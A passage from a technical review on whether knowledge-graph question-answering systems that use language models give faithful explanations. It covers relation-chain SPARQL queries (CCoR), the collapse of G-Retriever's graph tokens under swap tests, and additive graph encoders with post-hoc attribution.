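In the design that ties the path most closely to the answer, a database runs the path as a query and returns the result. Systems that predate large language models also translated questions into formal queries, but these often failed to run or returned nothing. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model builds the query step by step. In its example, a user wants a list of the American directors who have worked with Best Actor Oscar winners.

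Beam search handles this question badly. The researchers count 97 winners of the award, and a search that keeps three entities per hop discards 94 of them. It can't reach any director who worked only with those 94. The user would see three true paths, with no sign that the search had dropped most of the evidence. Some of the discarded actors may not have had a readable name. In the researchers' example, Adrien Brody can appear in the graph only as the code m.0f4vbz, which gives a language model no basis for deciding whether to keep him.

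Their system, CCoR, avoids this by searching over relations and leaving the entities unspecified until the end. It splits the question into a *main chain*, which finds candidates, and a *constraint chain*, which filters them:

```
Main chain:
Best Actor Oscar → award.winner → work.with → {Steven Spielberg, Tom Hooper, ...}

Constraint chain:
{Steven Spielberg, Tom Hooper, ...} → nationality.of → America

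Answer:
the directors who are in both sets
```

To build the main chain, a program lists the relations that could come next. The language model scores each one on how well it fits the question, how consistent it is with the chain so far, and how close it seems to bring the search to the answer. The search keeps the top three relations and tries the best first, saving the others in case it has to go back. After each step, the model judges whether the chain is correct and complete. If the chain is incomplete, the model judges whether it has reached the kind of thing that would answer the question. Once the chain has reached directors, the only part of the question it hasn't covered is the word "American", so the model starts a constraint chain.

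The system then writes both chains as a query in SPARQL, a standard language for querying graphs, and runs it. In set notation, the final answer is the intersection of the candidates and the entities that satisfy the constraint:

*E*(final) = *E*(candidates) ∩ *E*(constraint)

The query includes all 97 actors because nothing has removed any of them. Hooper is among the candidates but not in the intersection, because he is British. A system that relied on a language model's memory to check nationality might have called him American, which is the mistake Liu and colleagues use to illustrate the older approach.

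Users can check more in this design than in the others. Someone who knows SPARQL can rerun the query, inspect the set of entities at each step, or delete the nationality condition and see which people the query then returns. The answer follows from the query and the graph, so the path explains how the system gets from the chosen relations to the answer.

The path doesn't explain why the model chose those relations. If the graph also had a place_of_birth relation, the model might have used it to decide who is American. The query would have run just as well but returned a somewhat different list. The model also still prunes the relations to three at each step, and a user who sees the finished query doesn't see the ones it dropped.

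Running a query also works only if the graph contains the necessary relations. In the Canberra example, a query for the majority party would return nothing, while Think-on-Graph could supply the party from memory. In such cases, CCoR also falls back on the language model, which filters the candidates from memory if the constraint chain fails and answers the whole question from memory if the main chain fails. The system logs each fallback, and the researchers use the logs to score how much its answers rely on the graph. An interface would need to show these fallbacks too, because an answer from memory can look identical to one from a query.

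The tighter design didn't reduce accuracy. On 500 CWQ questions with explicit constraints, Liu and colleagues found that CCoR answered 68.4% correctly, compared with 50.8% for Think-on-Graph, with both systems using GPT-4.1-mini.

### What the researchers meant by "faithful", and what they tested

These teams all describe their systems as faithful, interpretable or explainable, but they use the words for different properties and test those properties in different ways.

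| System | What the claim refers to | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs, by Luo and colleagues | Plans that exist in the graph, and explanations based on the retrieved paths | Whether the paths reach the correct answers, plus case studies |
| Think-on-Graph, by Sun and colleagues | Paths that users can trace and correct | Overlap with reference paths, plus a worked example of a correction |
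| Paths-over-Graph, by Tan and colleagues | Paths that contain the question's entities, the answer and the steps between them | Overlap with reference paths, the source of each answer, and three case studies |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning, by Luo and colleagues | Paths whose every triple is in the graph | The share of correct answers whose path is in the graph |
| CCoR, by Liu and colleagues | Answers that come from the graph and not from memory | The share of answers that come from completed queries |

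The premise that the path is in the graph has the best evidence, since the constrained system met it every time. Whether the path supports the answer is harder to measure. The nearest these evaluations come is the overlap test, which uses the reference query that accompanies each benchmark question:

overlap = relations in both the displayed paths and the reference query ÷ relations in the reference query

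For the Kingston question, the reference relations would be capital_of and language_spoken. The Bob Marley path would score 0, and a path that used capital_of but not language_spoken would score 0.5. The measure ignores the order of the relations. It also doesn't penalise irrelevant relations, so a system that displays many paths has an advantage.

Among Think-on-Graph's correct answers, an average of 30% had paths identical to the reference, and 21% had paths that shared no relation with it. Sun and colleagues interpret the paths with no overlap as new routes to the answer. Some may be, since a graph can contain several good routes, but the overlap score can't distinguish them from irrelevant paths shown when the model answered from memory. *Paths-over-Graph* had higher overlap on WebQSP, where about 60% of its correct answers had paths that overlapped completely with the reference.

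An experiment that Tan and colleagues designed to study graph structure also bears on whether paths support answers. Their program groups similar links, and one version of the system keeps only one randomly chosen relation from each group. With GPT-3.5, this version answered 71.9% of CWQ questions correctly, compared with 74.7% for the normal system. With GPT-4, the figures were 78.5% and 81.4%. The researchers take these results as evidence that graph structure is crucial. The results also suggest that the exact relation in a path often has little effect on the model's answer, even though a reader would rely on that relation to judge whether the path supports the answer. The strength of this evidence depends on how many groups contained more than one relation.

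*Reasoning on Graphs* includes a rough test of whether answers depend on paths. Luo and colleagues replaced the retrieved paths with random ones from the graph and measured F1, a score that combines precision with the share of correct answers found. On WebQSP, F1 fell from 70.8 to 35.2. The system scored 49.7 with no paths, so the random paths misled the model, which was clearly using its prompt. On CWQ, however, random paths scored slightly higher than no paths (37.6 against 33.8), while the real paths scored 56.2. These are averages over a whole benchmark, so a user can't learn from them whether a particular answer depended on the path beside it. Tests that change the evidence for one question at a time are better suited to that.

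The premise that readers can use the paths has the least evidence. Luo and colleagues state in both papers that their research involved no human subjects, and their evidence for interpretability consists of examples they chose themselves.

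## How graph tokens work, and whether they carry the graph

Nobody can read a graph token, so researchers can only find out what it contributes by experimenting on it. G-Retriever suits this because it gives the language model the same subgraph twice, once as a token and once in words, and researchers can change one while leaving the other alone. When they did this to the standard system, they found that the system couldn't work without the token but made almost no use of the graph information in it.

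### How G-Retriever chooses its facts

G-Retriever ranks nodes and links by the *cosine similarity* between their embeddings and the question's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. On WebQSP, G-Retriever keeps the three most similar nodes and the five most similar links.

These pieces may be scattered across the graph. To join them, the program solves a version of the *prize-collecting Steiner tree* problem, which asks which connected part of a network collects the most in prizes after paying for the links it uses. The top three nodes carry prizes of 3, 2 and 1, and the top five links carry prizes of 5 down to 1. Everything else carries no prize, and every link costs 0.5. The program looks for the connected subgraph with the highest score:

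score = prizes of its nodes + prizes of its links − 0.5 × number of links

In the Kingston example, suppose that Kingston and English are the two nodes most similar to the question, and that language_spoken and capital_of are the two most similar links. Suppose also that Jamaica has no prize, since the question doesn't name it. The chain from Kingston to English then scores 3 + 2 + 5 + 4 − 1 = 13. It includes Jamaica only because Jamaica connects the other two nodes.

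Now suppose that sang_in is the third most similar link, since singing and speaking are related. Adding Bob Marley through that link raises the score by 3 for similarity and lowers it by 0.5 for size, so the program adds him. The score is higher when the selected facts resemble the question and are few, but it doesn't depend on whether they form a route from the question to an answer. The program therefore selects a connected set of facts that may or may not contain a reasoning path.

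### From the subgraph to one vector

A graph encoder then processes the subgraph. G-Retriever's default encoder is a *graph transformer*, a graph neural network that uses learned weights to set how much each neighbour's message counts. It runs four rounds of message passing, and the program averages the resulting node vectors into one vector, *h*, of 1,024 numbers. A small network called the *projector* converts *h* into the graph token, *t*:

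*t* = *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of learned weights, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are learned constants. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The token has as many numbers as a word embedding in Llama-2-7B and comes first in the input, before the written subgraph and the question.

In the standard setup, the language model stays frozen, and training adjusts only the encoder and the projector to raise the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. This objective doesn't depend directly on what the token contains, so training doesn't penalize a token with no information about the graph if the answers are right. The encoder never receives the question, so the question can affect the token only through the choice of subgraph.

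### Why each node has no simple share of the token

It would be helpful to divide a token among the nodes and report, for instance, that most of it came from Jamaica. An invented example shows why message passing makes this difficult. Give each node a single number instead of a vector, and update all three nodes once with this rule:

new value = the larger of 0 and (own value + average of the neighbours' values)

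Many graph neural networks replace negative results with zero. Let Kingston start at 12, Jamaica at −6 and English at 6. Kingston's only neighbour is Jamaica, so its new value is 12 − 6 = 6. Jamaica has two neighbours, so its new value is −6 + (12 + 6)/2 = 3. English's only neighbour is also Jamaica, so its new value is 6 − 6 = 0. The output is the average of the three new values, which is 3.

There are two obvious ways to divide the output among the nodes. One divides each new value by three. The other sets a node's starting value to zero, reruns the update and measures how far the output falls.

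| Node | Starting value | New value | Share of the average | Fall in the output without its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingston | 12 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Jamaica | −6 | 3 | 1 | −6 |
| English | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3 | −2 |

The two methods give different results. English has no share of the average, yet removing it lowers the output by 1, because its value reached the output through Jamaica. The falls from removing each node also don't add up to the output. If the rule kept negative numbers, the falls would be 6, −6 and 3, and they would add up. Replacing negatives with zero makes each node's effect depend on the others. For example, if Kingston had started at 0, removing English would have changed nothing.

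G-Retriever's encoder does this four times with vectors, and its weights depend on the nodes. The projector then adds another step that doesn't preserve sums. Ex-GraphRAG, which the next section covers, uses a different kind of encoder to avoid the problem.

### Nearly the same token for every question

The system built by He and colleagues scored 70.5% on WebQSP, but only 54.6% without the graph encoder and 57.0% without the written subgraph. These results gave them reason to think that the graph token mattered, and they concluded that the two forms of the graph complement each other.

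In another, less encouraging test, the researchers built a simpler system that passed the graph to the language model only as a single vector, and asked it to name the nodes and links that supported its answers to questions about images. In a manual check of 100 responses, only 31% of the nodes and 12% of the links it named were in the graph, compared with 77% and 76% for G-Retriever. In one case, the simpler system said that an elephant in the bushes was a deer and listed three links to support this. The researchers suggested that the model couldn't recover a whole graph from one vector.

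Di Francesco and colleagues tested whether different graphs produce different tokens, as they should if the tokens carry information about their graphs. They retrained G-Retriever on the three benchmarks that He and colleagues had used: WebQSP; SceneGraphs, which has questions about the objects in an image; and ExplaGraphs, which asks whether one argument supports or counters another. The average cosine similarity between tokens was between 0.985 and 0.998 in all nine configurations. The researchers call this high similarity *token collapse*. The configurations covered three graph encoders, two language models (Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B), and both frozen and fine-tuned versions of Llama.

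The encoders' outputs had an average similarity of only 0.423 to 0.693 before the projector, so the projector removed most of the variation.

Each token was therefore a large vector common to all questions plus a small remainder specific to one question. The remainder was only 4% to 12% as long as the common vector, but it could still matter because the tokens were 22 to 97 times as long as an ordinary word embedding. On WebQSP, the remainder was about 1.7 times as long as a typical word embedding. Measuring the tokens can't show whether the model used the remainder, so the researchers also altered it and checked whether the answers changed.

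### What happens when the token changes

Di Francesco and colleagues kept the trained system fixed and replaced only the token. They used three main replacements:

- MEAN uses the average of the tokens from the training set.
- SWAP uses the token from another test question.
- GSWAP computes a new token from another question's graph, but keeps any information about the original question that the encoder receives.

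In G-Retriever, SWAP and GSWAP are the same test with different pairs of questions, because the encoder doesn't receive the question. They are different tests in systems whose encoder receives it.

The scores also vary a little by chance. When the researchers ran the same WebQSP model twice without changes, 63% of the generated answers differed in some way and the score moved by 1.04 points. They therefore counted an effect only if it was larger than two points and would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

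The table shows the scores for Llama-2-7B, in percent, on 554 questions from ExplaGraphs, 2,000 from SceneGraphs and 1,628 from WebQSP.

| Input to the language model | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original token and written graph | 85.56 | 81.35 | 70.33 |
| MEAN | 85.38 | 81.00 | 68.49 |
| SWAP | 84.30 | 80.15 | 69.41 |
| GSWAP | 84.48 | 80.25 | 69.78 |
| A token of zeros | 3.61 | 11.30 | 10.69 |
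| Original token, no written graph | 66.43 | 30.20 | 41.34 |
| A constant that never saw a graph, and the written graph | 85.56 | 81.40 | 71.25 |

None of the three replacements had an effect that met the threshold. MEAN on WebQSP came closest, with a loss of 1.84 points, so a small effect remains possible. The researchers also computed tokens from damaged graphs, with wrong entities, rewired links or wrong relations, and again found no effect that met the threshold.

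Setting the token to zero, by contrast, lowered the score by 60 to 82 points. ExplaGraphs has only two possible answers, so a score below 4% suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving valid ones. The model needed only the part of the token that was the same for every question, so a removal test, which measures how far the score falls without the token, would misleadingly make it look like the most important evidence in the prompt. Shrinking the token to the length of an ordinary word embedding lowered the score about as much, even though the token still pointed in the same direction.

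The last row of the table confirms this. A version of the system trained with a learned constant as the projector's input, instead of the encoder's output, matched or slightly beat G-Retriever on all three benchmarks. The collapsed token therefore works as an ordinary soft prompt, a learned vector that prepares the model for a task.

The results with the constant also change how to read the original evidence that the two forms of the graph complement each other. According to Di Francesco and colleagues, He and colleagues had compared G-Retriever with plain prompt tuning, which trains the input vectors directly. In the new experiments on WebQSP, plain prompt tuning had 40,960 trainable parameters and scored 52.2%, while the constant passed through a projector had about 10.5 million and scored 71.3%. Removing the graph encoder had also removed most of the system's trainable parameters, which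 could account for the whole loss.

Most of the information about the graph came from the text. Deleting the written graph lowered scores by 19 points on ExplaGraphs, 51 on SceneGraphs and 29 on WebQSP. Part of that drop may have occurred because the model had always seen a written graph during training. But the graph token didn't make up for the missing text. On WebQSP without the text, G-Retriever scored 41.3% and the version with a constant scored 42.6%. The remaining correct answers probably came from parametric memory.

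Qwen2.5-3B on ExplaGraphs is an exception. Its tokens had also collapsed, with an average similarity of 0.998, but GSWAP still lowered the score by 4.51 points. A nearly constant token can therefore still affect answers through the little that varies, though the evidence for this is fragile. SWAP makes the same kind of change with different pairs of questions, and it lowered the score by only 2.17 points, which could have been chance. This model also scored higher without the written graph (78.9%) than with it (74.4%), so it wasn't making good use of the text either.

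### Why the tokens collapse

The projector is part of the explanation. When the numbers going into a sigmoid are close to zero, the function is almost a straight line:

σ(*x*) ≈ ½ + *x*/4

Inputs of −0.2 and 0.2, which have opposite signs, become 0.45 and 0.55. Every output contains the same half, and the differences shrink to a quarter of their size. Substituting this into the projector's formula gives:

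*t* ≈ (½*W*₂**1** + ¼*W*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂) + ¼*W*₂*W*₁*h*

The bold **1** stands for a list of ones. Nothing inside the brackets depends on *h*, so that part of the token is the same for every graph. When Di Francesco and colleagues passed 500 random vectors of length 10 through an untrained projector, the average similarity of the outputs was already 0.992.

Training also seems to be part of the reason the tokens are so similar. The written graph already contains the facts, so the system can answer correctly without keeping the tokens distinct. On ExplaGraphs, the researchers replaced the sigmoid with GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. After training, the tokens still had an average similarity of 0.914, and the score fell from 85.6% to 73.3%.

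They then trained the encoder separately to produce outputs very different from one another, and froze it. With a sigmoid projector, the tokens still collapsed. With GELU, the average similarity fell to 0.323, but the score also fell to 57.8%, below the 58.8% that always giving the more common answer would have scored. The single token had been serving as the system's soft prompt, and it apparently couldn't do that while also varying from graph to graph.

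Neither factor fully explains the collapse. The researchers also tested three later methods, GRAG, GRETPool and GraSP, on the subgraphs that G-Retriever had selected for WebQSP. GraSP's tokens collapsed even though it replaces the sigmoid with a different function. The tokens also collapsed in a version of GRETPool with 100 tokens per graph, so a single token's limited capacity isn't the cause. Across six configurations, the average similarity was at least 0.997, and no change to the tokens had an effect that met the threshold. These were single training runs of adapted systems, so they show that collapse recurs but not that it always happens.

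### Tokens that vary but go unused

Di Francesco and colleagues also tried to repair the system. They first trained the graph encoder without the language model. The encoder now received the question as well as the graph, and training pushed its output towards an embedding of the correct answer and away from those of answers to other questions. For ExplaGraphs, which has only two possible answers, the target was the written graph. They then froze the encoder and trained a GELU projector together with a second token, a learned constant that could serve as the soft prompt.

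The tokens no longer collapsed. With Llama 2, their average similarity was between 0.099 and 0.142. The table shows how the scores changed, and how far the repaired system's scores fell when GSWAP supplied the wrong graph for its token.

| Language model and benchmark | G-Retriever | Repaired system | Change in the repaired system under GSWAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, WebQSP | 70.33 | 69.90 | −1.97 |
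| Llama-2-7B, SceneGraphs | 81.35 | 72.50 | −5.30 |
| Llama-2-7B, ExplaGraphs | 85.56 | 85.74 | −1.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, WebQSP | 57.13 | 65.79 | −2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SceneGraphs | 76.05 | 72.65 | −6.50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ExplaGraphs | 74.37 | 83.94 | +0.36 |

The effect of the wrong graph met the threshold in three of the six cases: both models on SceneGraphs, and Qwen on WebQSP. On SceneGraphs, the repaired systems relied on the graph in the token but were less accurate than the originals. On ExplaGraphs, Qwen improved by almost ten points without measurable use of the graph in the token.

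A token that varies may not be useful evidence, because it may contain something other than the graph. To find out what the tokens contained, the researchers fitted a linear map from tokens to embeddings of the question, the answer or the written graph, then ranked all the candidates by how well they matched each token. On ExplaGraphs with Llama 2, the correct graph had a median rank of 41 out of 277, compared with 139 for a constant token. The tokens contained information about their graphs, but exchanging those graphs didn't change the score.

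On WebQSP, the tokens revealed more about the question and the answer than about the graph. The researchers then trained a version whose encoder received no information about the entities in the graph, and it scored 72.7%, higher than both G-Retriever and the full repair. Replacing its tokens with their average lowered the score by 6.1 points, so the model was using them, but GSWAP lowered it by slightly less than two. The encoder had apparently learned to predict the answer from the question, and the tokens passed on that prediction. Someone who only checked whether the tokens affected the answer would have mistaken the prediction for graph evidence.

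The researchers also tried to force the model to rely on the token by hiding 40% of the written links during training. When they tested the model with the full text, giving the token another graph's entities raised the score by 2.0 points. The model had learned to cope with incomplete text rather than look for the missing facts in the token.

### A test that rules out memory

When a model answers WebQSP questions correctly, it is unclear how much of its success comes from facts it learned in training. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar et al., 2025) avoids this problem with CLEGR, a benchmark of about 54,000 questions on 1,000 invented subway maps. A program generated the maps at random, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Some questions ask for a single fact, such as what music plays at a station. Others require reasoning over the map, such as finding when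 the oldest line on the shortest route between two stations was built.

The researchers compared models with graph encoders against models with ordinary soft prompts. Every model received the map in words, so the soft-prompted models still had the graph. Both kinds of model did very well on the questions about single facts. On the reasoning questions, two encoder-based systems, GraphToken and TEA-GLM, did little or no better than the soft prompts. G-Retriever did worse, perhaps because its selection step left out parts of the map needed to answer the questions.

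The results were similar on maps with nearly three times as many stations, and on invented computer networks without further training. The soft-prompted models could get the map only from the text, yet they matched the systems that also had a graph token. This supports the finding that text supplies most of the usable evidence when both forms are available, and extends it to newer language models, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.5B, though these are still small by the standards of late 2026. CLEGR also measures only accuracy, so a model could have used its graph tokens for facts that it would otherwise have taken from the text.

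### When graph tokens do carry information

The same researchers found an important exception on Cora and CiteSeer, two networks of scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to sort each paper into a topic. The prompt contained the paper's text but not its neighbours' text, so a graph token was the only source of information about the links. Llama3-8B correctly sorted 28.7% of the Cora papers and 18.2% of the CiteSeer papers with a soft prompt, and 86.7% and 53.2% with GraphToken.

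Petkar and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier directly on the graph tokens, and it did nearly as well as the complete systems. The tokens therefore held almost all the information the task needed, and the language model did little more than turn it into a label. A graph neural network with no language model did slightly better on Cora, at 87.3%, and much better on CiteSeer, at 72.3%.

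These results suggest that collapse isn't inevitable, and that a token is more likely to carry information when the text can't supply it. But that information may be the encoder's prediction rather than the evidence behind it. A token that encoded only a paper's topic would score perfectly on this test without containing anything about which citations indicated that topic.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) add to this concern in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, which tested six released systems by changing the instructions while keeping the graph tokens the same. One system, LLaGA, assigned 87.5% of Cora papers to the correct topic with its usual instruction. When asked for the *least* likely topic, it repeated its original correct answer about 98% of the time. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a sentence about ducks planning a concert in the park, it still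 gave a topic nearly every time. LLaGA had evidently learned to convert graph tokens into labels regardless of the prompt.

Other systems had the opposite problem. Rewording the instruction lowered GraphGPT's accuracy on a set of computer science papers from 62.5% to 39.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tokens preserve relevant information from the graph but that the models use it inconsistently. They also found that systems that received the graph only as text were less accurate on these tasks.

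Even when tokens carry information, it is hard to tell which ones matter. In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the graph tokens that produced the strongest activations inside LLaGA and TEA-GLM. LLaGA uses 111 tokens for each paper in the Cora dataset, most of which can stand for individual neighbours. Removing the two tokens with the strongest activations lowered its accuracy only from 88.4% to 88.0%, while removing two others at random lowered it to 80.5%. Both changes shortened the input equally, so the difference must come from which tokens were removed. The two strongest were always padding, which fills the unused places when a paper has few neighbours, so an explanation that highlighted the most active tokens would have highlighted tokens with no content.

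In *NAG*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the separate encoder and having the language model process the graph's structure directly. They argue that a separate encoder leaves the language model to match abstract graph tokens to the words in the prompt without help.

### What a G-Retriever user can see

Token collapse, surprisingly, makes G-Retriever's answers easier for users to interpret. In the standard version with Llama 2, the graph tokens, which people can't read, were almost the same for every question, so they can't explain why the system gave one answer and not another. The difference came from the written subgraph, which people can read. Anyone who wants to rely on this should first run the swap tests on their own system, given the exception with Qwen and the results for repaired tokens.

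The subgraph is still not a reasoning path. For the Kingston question, a user might see Kingston, Jamaica, English and Bob Marley, along with the links between them. Both language_spoken and sang_in lead to "English", and the subgraph doesn't show which one the model used, if either.

The display can also include facts that the model never received. G-Retriever cuts off the written subgraph after 512 tokens, but the average WebQSP subgraph takes 610, so an interface that showed the whole subgraph would sometimes include text that had been cut.

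Even when a graph is readable, the model may not use it well. Di Francesco and colleagues later tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B, without further training, on all 554 ExplaGraphs test questions, both with and without the complete graph written out in words. Adding the graph corrected 68 answers and made 50 correct answers wrong. One of those 50 questions paired two arguments about whether legal organ sales would help or exploit the poor. The model correctly answered that the arguments conflicted when it had no graph, but answered incorrectly when given a graph stating that aiding the poor "is not" exploiting them.

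A user of a system that passes only a vector has no written subgraph to inspect, and reading the vector directly has not worked well so far. Zhang and colleagues tried this with TEA-GLM using the *logit lens*, which takes the model's internal state at each layer and finds the word the model would produce from it. Most of the graph tokens yielded word fragments, punctuation or generic terms, with low probabilities. In the later layers, the first two tokens often yielded "paper", which doesn't help a user understand why the model put a particular paper under a particular topic, because it describes any node in a citation network.

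## Recovering an explanation from a graph encoder

Attempts to read graph tokens directly have recovered little, but developers can study a vector-based system in other ways. They can build an encoder whose output divides exactly among the nodes, or estimate afterwards how much each node influenced an ordinary encoder's output. They can also remove facts from the graph and see whether the answer changes, which doesn't require examining the internals. The last premise of the argument for showing paths is that a system passing vectors can't explain its answers as well by other means. That premise would be false if any of these methods worked as well as a written path.

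### An encoder whose output adds up

Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, replaced G-Retriever's encoder with M-GNAN, which doesn't pass messages between nodes. They based M-GNAN on the additive network that Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024) introduced in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*. An additive network computes a number for each node separately, then adds the numbers with weights that depend on distance. It is interpretable by design in Rudin's sense, because the terms of the sum are the explanation.

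The original network learned a separate function for each feature of a node, such as whether an atom is calcium. The individual numbers in a text embedding have no such meaning, so M-GNAN applies one function to the whole embedding:

output = Σ *f*(*x*ⱼ) × *w*ⱼ, summed over all nodes *j*

*w*ⱼ = Σ *ρ*(1/(1 + *d*ᵢⱼ)) ÷ *n*ᵢⱼ, summed over all nodes *i*

Here *x*ⱼ is the embedding of node *j*, and *f* is a neural network that turns it into a number. The distance *d*ᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest route between *i* and *j*, and *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of nodes at that distance from *i*. The learned function *ρ* sets how much a node counts at each distance. A node's score is its term in the first sum, *f*(*x*ⱼ) × *w*ⱼ.

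The chain from Kingston through Jamaica to English can serve as an example, with invented numbers. If *ρ* is 1 for a node's distance to itself, 0.5 for one link and 0.2 for two, then Kingston counts 1 towards itself and 0.2 towards English. It counts 0.25 towards Jamaica, because Jamaica's two neighbours share the 0.5. Kingston's weight is the sum, 1.45.

| Node | *f*(*x*) | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
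| Kingston | 4 | 1.45 | 5.8 |
| Jamaica | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.2 |
| English | 6 | 1.45 | 8.7 |
| Total | | | 14.7 |

The scores add up exactly to the output. The function *f* can be as complicated as any other neural network, because it handles one node at a time and the nodes combine only by addition.

However, a node's score doesn't show how the output would change if that node were removed. Jamaica scores 0.2, but it is the only connection between Kingston and English. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues treat unconnected nodes as infinitely far apart. If *ρ* gives zero at that distance, then without Jamaica the other two nodes count only towards themselves. The output falls by 4.7 to 4 + 6 = 10, a drop more than 20 times Jamaica's score.

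There is also more than one exact way to divide the output. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, give an example with two linked nodes, where *f* is 1 for the first node and 0 for the second, and each counts towards the other with a weight of 0.5. The output is 1.5. If each node gets credit for what it receives, the scores are 1 and 0.5, even though the second node contributed nothing. They criticise additive networks for reporting scores like these. Kor Sade and colleagues instead credit the node that each number came from, which gives 1.5 and 0.

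Another of their criticisms does apply to M-GNAN: because each score multiplies *f* by a weight, it mixes what a node contains with where the node is. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues propose an additive network with separate terms for a node's features, the patterns of links around it and the interaction between the two. The network identified the known explanations almost perfectly on two artificial datasets, but they didn't test it with a language model.

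For questions about facts, a bigger limitation is that M-GNAN's formula contains no relation names. The routes from Kingston to English through Jamaica and through Bob Marley are equally long, so the formula does not distinguish them. A user might learn that "English" has a high score, but not whether it was included because of language_spoken or sang_in. A reasoning path shows how the entities are related.

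### What the exact scores cost, and what they revealed

Kor Sade and colleagues tested their system on STaRK-Prime, a set of questions about a biomedical knowledge graph, using Llama 3.1 8B as the language model. They compared M-GNAN with three standard message-passing encoders, GAT, GCN and GIN. In the single-hop setting, retrieval started from the four nodes most similar to the question and went one link further. In the multi-hop setting, it went up to three links away and returned larger subgraphs.

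The table shows Hits@1, the share of questions for which the system's first answer was correct.

| Encoder | Written subgraph | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | Complete | 0.297 | 0.282 |
| GCN | Complete | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| GIN | Complete | 0.292 | 0.341 |
| M-GNAN | Complete | 0.285 | 0.293 |
| M-GNAN | Complete, with the 25 top-scoring nodes emphasised | 0.289 | 0.283 |
| M-GNAN | Only the 25 top-scoring nodes | 0.257 | 0.212 |

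In the single-hop setting, M-GNAN was about one percentage point behind the best standard encoder. In the multi-hop setting, it was almost five points behind GIN. The researchers attribute this gap to the additive design, which limits how well the encoder can represent interactions between nodes. That can't be the whole explanation, because GAT and GCN are not additive and also fell behind GIN. The researchers didn't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

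They then examined a question that asked for tablets or capsules that act on the protein MAPK1. Of about 200 retrieved nodes, three held 60% of the total importance: MAPK1 (0.252), the related protein MAPK14 (0.234) and MAP3K4 (0.114), which acts earlier in the same signalling chain. All three are proteins, although the question asked for drugs. From these scores, a developer could conclude that the encoder had concentrated on the right part of biology, but a user would not learn which drugs act on MAPK1 or which fact in the graph establishes it.

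Most of the other nodes scored less than 0.02. They included drug classes, signalling pathways and protein families, many of which connected the high-scoring nodes to one another. When the researchers kept only the ten top-scoring nodes and their immediate neighbours, the subgraph broke into separate pieces.

They use this to explain why keeping only the top 25 nodes lowered multi-hop Hits@1 from 0.293 to 0.212, a relative fall of 28%. The fall was 10% in the single-hop setting, where chains are shorter. The explanation is plausible, because if a program deleted Jamaica from the Kingston subgraph for its low score, the model would see Kingston and English with nothing to connect them. A developer who used the scores to shorten prompts would delete the middle of reasoning paths.

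But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the connecting nodes, because it removed everything outside the top 25. For a question like the one about MAPK1, the removed nodes could include the drugs that are the correct answers. Removing only the connecting nodes would test the explanation more directly, as would comparing the result with that of removing the same number of nodes at random.

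### From the encoder's output to the answer

The language model in Ex-GraphRAG receives the subgraph as text, along with the graph token. The pruning experiment changed that text, so the fall in accuracy shows that the model needed the text, but not that it used the token or that the encoder's scores reflect what mattered to the answer.

The scores are exact only for the encoder's output. A projector, which generally doesn't preserve sums, then converts that output into the token, and the language model combines the token with the text and its parametric memory. Kor Sade and colleagues didn't report a test that swapped or removed the token. Their system takes this design from G-Retriever, whose tokens collapsed, so the scores could exactly explain an encoder output that had little effect on the answer.

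Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, found that a system can fail to turn information in a graph into an answer. They asked systems for the number of links, from one to five, between two nodes in each of four graphs. G-Retriever scored 0% on all four under strict marking, partly because it never answered with just a number. When the researchers extracted a number from its longer outputs, it scored 23.2% and 20.3% on the two citation graphs, close to the 20% expected from guessing. A graph neural network with no language model scored 32.1% and 45.3% on the same two graphs. This gap did not appear on the other two graphs, where G-Retriever's extracted answers were about as accurate as the graph network's or more accurate.

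Kor Sade and colleagues also acknowledge that they used one dataset, examined one question in detail, and didn't compare their scores with post-hoc attribution on the same system or test whether the scores help people check answers. Ex-GraphRAG shows that an encoder can be open to inspection with a modest loss of accuracy, at least in the single-hop setting, but it doesn't yet show that the inspection explains the answers.

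### Explaining an ordinary encoder afterwards

A developer who wants GIN's higher accuracy could keep GIN and use post-hoc attribution to explain its predictions. GNNExplainer, for example, looks for a small part of the graph that carries as much information as possible about the network's prediction. Many such methods weaken some links, rerun the network and check whether the prediction changes.

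According to Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *NICE*, weakening a link removes the information in its message and also makes the messages smaller overall than those the network normally handles. If one link carries 40% of the total squared size of the messages in a round and a method halves its message, then by their formula the total falls to at most 1 − (1 − 0.5²) × 0.4 = 0.7 of what it was. The discrepancy grows over successive rounds, so a changed prediction may come from the unusual scale rather than the lost information. G-Retriever failed in a similar way when researchers set its token to zero.

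The researchers found the same shift when they kept the links known to be the correct explanation and masked the rest, so the problem doesn't come from choosing the wrong links. They solve it by replacing part of each message with random noise of the same size, which removes information without shrinking the messages. Across eight benchmarks, their method identified the correct links better on average than the best existing one, but the task in these benchmarks was graph classification, with no language model involved.

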